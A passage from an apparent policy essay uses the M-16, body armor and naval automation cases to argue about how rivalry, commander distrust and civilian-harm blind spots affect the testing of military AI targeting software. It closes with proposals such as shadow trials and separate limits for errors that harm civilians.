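The M-16 rifle reached troops in Vietnam before it was ready, partly because of institutional resistance and partly because of haste. The rifle came from outside the Army's weapons bureaucracy, which preferred heavier rifles for long-range shooting. The Army's resistance cut short the usual development of a new weapon, and then the war created an urgent demand for the rifle. James Fallows, in an article excerpted by Bunk, a history site, calls the early rifle "a brilliant technical success" that bureaucratic pressures ruined.

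One problem was the ammunition. DuPont could not mass-produce the original powder to the required standard, so from 1964 another company supplied most of the ammunition with a different powder, according to Time's *Powder Pains*. The firearms writer Bartocci thinks the change was reasonable, but says nobody tested the rifle and the new ammunition together before sending them to Vietnam. Bartocci puts more of the blame on the Army's failure to plate the rifle's chamber with chrome. Unplated chambers rusted in the humidity however often soldiers cleaned them, according to HistoryNet. The troops also had no cleaning kits made for the rifle, and no cleaning instructions until mid-1967.

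By then the M-16 had been in combat for about a year and a half. Soldiers wrote home about rifles that jammed, their parents complained to Congress, and a House subcommittee investigated. *Time* called the jamming less severe than some critics claimed, but reported that the Pentagon had ordered changes to every M-16, including about 135,000 in Vietnam. *The AR-15 … the M-16*, a book chapter on the rifle, says that Army officials' failure to correct the ammunition "borders on criminal negligence."

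A realistic test could have revealed much of this. In military trials in Panama, the rifle malfunctioned once every 296 rounds on average, compared with once every 1,922 in acceptance tests. Firing the new ammunition in a humid climate for a few weeks would have added little time to a process that had already taken years. Despite that long delay, the Army screened the rifle too little before going to war. This resembles the rushed wartime fielding in the invented example, although the rifle's faults came from its design and supply as well as from untrained users.

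Steckler's other example of harmful haste is the untested body armor that the Army issued in the early 2000s. Soldiers can tell when a rifle jams, but they can't tell a weak armor plate from a strong one until a bullet hits it. User feedback therefore cannot replace shooting at sample plates in a laboratory. Withholding the armor would also have been risky, because an untested plate may still protect a soldier better than none. The Army could have tested samples from each batch while it delivered the rest, and recalled any batch that failed.

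Targeting software, like armor, can fail without its users noticing. An officer can see that the program has crashed, but won't know that it mistook a family's car for a militant's unless someone investigates the strike.

### Whether rivalry makes militaries cut corners

Some writers fear that competition between countries will shorten the testing that makes delay worthwhile. In *Technology Roulette* (CNAS, 2018), Danzig accepts that the US military has good reasons to seek superior technology, but argues that superiority is not the same as security. A technological lead may deter attacks, but it does not prevent accidents. Rivals also tend to copy new technology quickly, and some will have lower safety standards and less money for safety. One country's lead can therefore end with several countries running accident-prone systems near each other. Danzig also told Breaking Defense that keeping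 a human in the loop is a weaker safeguard than people assume, because that person sees the battle through data the machine supplies.

Scharre describes military competition in AI as a "security dilemma," in which one state's attempt to make itself safer makes another less safe. He rejects the phrase "AI arms race" because, by one scholarly definition, an arms race requires military spending to grow by more than 10 percent a year, and AI is too small a part of the Pentagon's budget to cause that. If each side thinks the other will field a weapon first, each has a reason to skip tests, and both may end up with unreliable weapons and no advantage. High-speed trading has caused similar trouble in financial markets, where programs reacting to each other have produced sudden crashes. Regulators responded with automatic trading halts, but no regulator can impose similar halts on rival militaries.

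Scharre argued in an article summarized by CNAS (2019) that believing in a race is more dangerous than falling behind. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) extends the argument to civilian AI policy and describes dismantling safety oversight to gain security as self-defeating.

Officials cite the AI race as a reason to accept more risk. Lawfare quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control, and the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy makes a milder version of the same argument. These statements show that rivalry puts pressure on safety checks, but not that it has caused an accident.

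The historical cases only partly support the idea that rivalry between countries makes militaries rush. The V-22's managers were hurrying to meet a funding deadline rather than to compete with a foreign aircraft. Ding traces the Vincennes and Patriot accidents mainly to design and contracting, and Aegis took 20 years to reach service despite the Cold War. Budget pressure can also make militaries hurry, and an agreement with China to test weapons properly would not remove it.

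### Whether distrust keeps bad weapons out of use

The main reply to the race argument is that commanders avoid weapons they cannot trust. Scharre acknowledges this incentive and notes that militaries often make equipment tougher than its commercial equivalent, even when this makes it heavier or harder to use. Steckler goes further and expects that no commander would field equipment that put friendly forces at unacceptable risk, even in a total war.

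Distrust can limit use, as it did when the squadrons left their Shadow drones behind and when the captain put off an AI update. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," but the soldier was talking about cheap drones that units can easily replace. The infantry in Vietnam could not stop using their rifles, and Hawley said Patriot crews had to use the faulty interface "whether they like it or not."

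Distrust can make a system more dangerous. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its crew found the touch-screen steering system confusing. According to Ding, the captain routinely ran it in a backup mode, partly because he did not understand some of its automated functions. That mode removed built-in safeguards and let sailors at different stations take over the steering. After the collision, the Navy surveyed its crews and found that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. It could have learned this before installing the screens.

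Militaries also accept more accidents than most employers would. Scharre counts more than 5,000 US service members killed in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all military deaths in that period. Commanders may therefore accept a weapon that puts their own troops at risk, especially if they expect it to help them win.

### Who bears the cost of a failure

A weapon that commanders fully trust may still endanger other people. Sullivan points out that taxpayers and civilians bear many of the consequences of failure. A commander has strong reasons to reject a missile that might explode on launch, but weaker reasons to reject software that sometimes targets the wrong house.

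Commanders may also never learn of the mistake. Sullivan cites military researchers who attributed about half of the civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification and found that people's tendency to see what they expect was a recurring problem. Often no one can establish afterward who was in a building. A headquarters under pressure to show success also has little reason to reopen a strike it has already recorded as correct.

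Because of this, screening in the invented example could lower the overall failure rate without reducing the failures that harm civilians. Suppose that 1.6 percentage points of the software's 2 percent failure rate are failures that waste missiles or endanger troops, and 0.4 points are failures that harm civilians. Commanders complain about the first kind, and engineers reduce those failures to 0.1 points. The overall rate falls to 0.5 percent, so three years of use lead to 15 failures instead of 60, but 12 of them harm civilians, as many as before.

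Sullivan's argument has limits. Civilian deaths can turn allies and local people against a military, and many officers want to avoid them for moral and legal reasons. Congress also sometimes cancels weapons that waste money. Still, these pressures usually come later and less reliably than the pressure from losing one's own soldiers. Testers who want to protect civilians therefore need a separate limit for errors that harm civilians, because an average failure rate can hide those errors and commanders may not ask for them to be fixed.

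### Removing paperwork and keeping the tests

The Pentagon holds that moving too slowly is now the greater risk. The best evidence for this comes from equipment that protects troops. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American forces urgently requested vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. Steckler writes that hundreds of soldiers and marines died because of delays of several years. The vehicles troops used in the meantime were so vulnerable that even an imperfect replacement would have saved lives.

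The same reasoning could justify quickly fielding software that warns of incoming missiles. It is harder to apply to software that recommends targets, because such software can lead to more mistakes in total even at a lower error rate. The Pentagon's strategy applies one judgment about risk to both. The Department of War also told its central AI office to measure how quickly units receive AI, how much they use it and how it affects missions, and to base future funding mainly on use and effects. These measures don't include error rates, so a program could receive more funding by spreading quickly even if it led to more mistakes.

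Plumb and Horowitz, who want much faster adoption, call the choice between speed and responsible use a "false dichotomy." They are right about procedures that don't check for faults, since officials can shorten the wait for a budget line or a second signature without making any weapon less reliable. Cutting tests also saves time, but it leaves officials knowing less about whether a weapon is reliable.

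More money could make some tests both faster and better. Steckler wants the Pentagon to hire people to attack its autonomous systems as an enemy would, for example by fooling their sensors or corrupting their training data. Steckler also recommends more simulators and drone ranges, and anonymous channels for troops to report failing equipment. Such channels might have ended the Shadow project years earlier, though they would be less useful for finding errors troops never see.

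Some checks take very little time if officials make them early, and officials can assess a program more honestly before they have spent large sums on it. When Jason Matheny directed the intelligence agencies' advanced research organization, he used a short list of questions before starting a program, including how soon a rival could turn the technology into a weapon and whether the United States would regret developing it if someone stole it.

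A command could run targeting software alongside its existing staff for a year without acting on the software's recommendations. In the invented example, the software would make 1,000 recommendations and fail about 20 times without harming anyone. Testers could study the failures, including those that would have harmed civilians, while the staff learned when to doubt the software. The results would be imperfect because the staff also make mistakes and may never learn what was in a building. But if war broke out during the trial, the command would at least have trained users and an estimate of how often the software was wrong.
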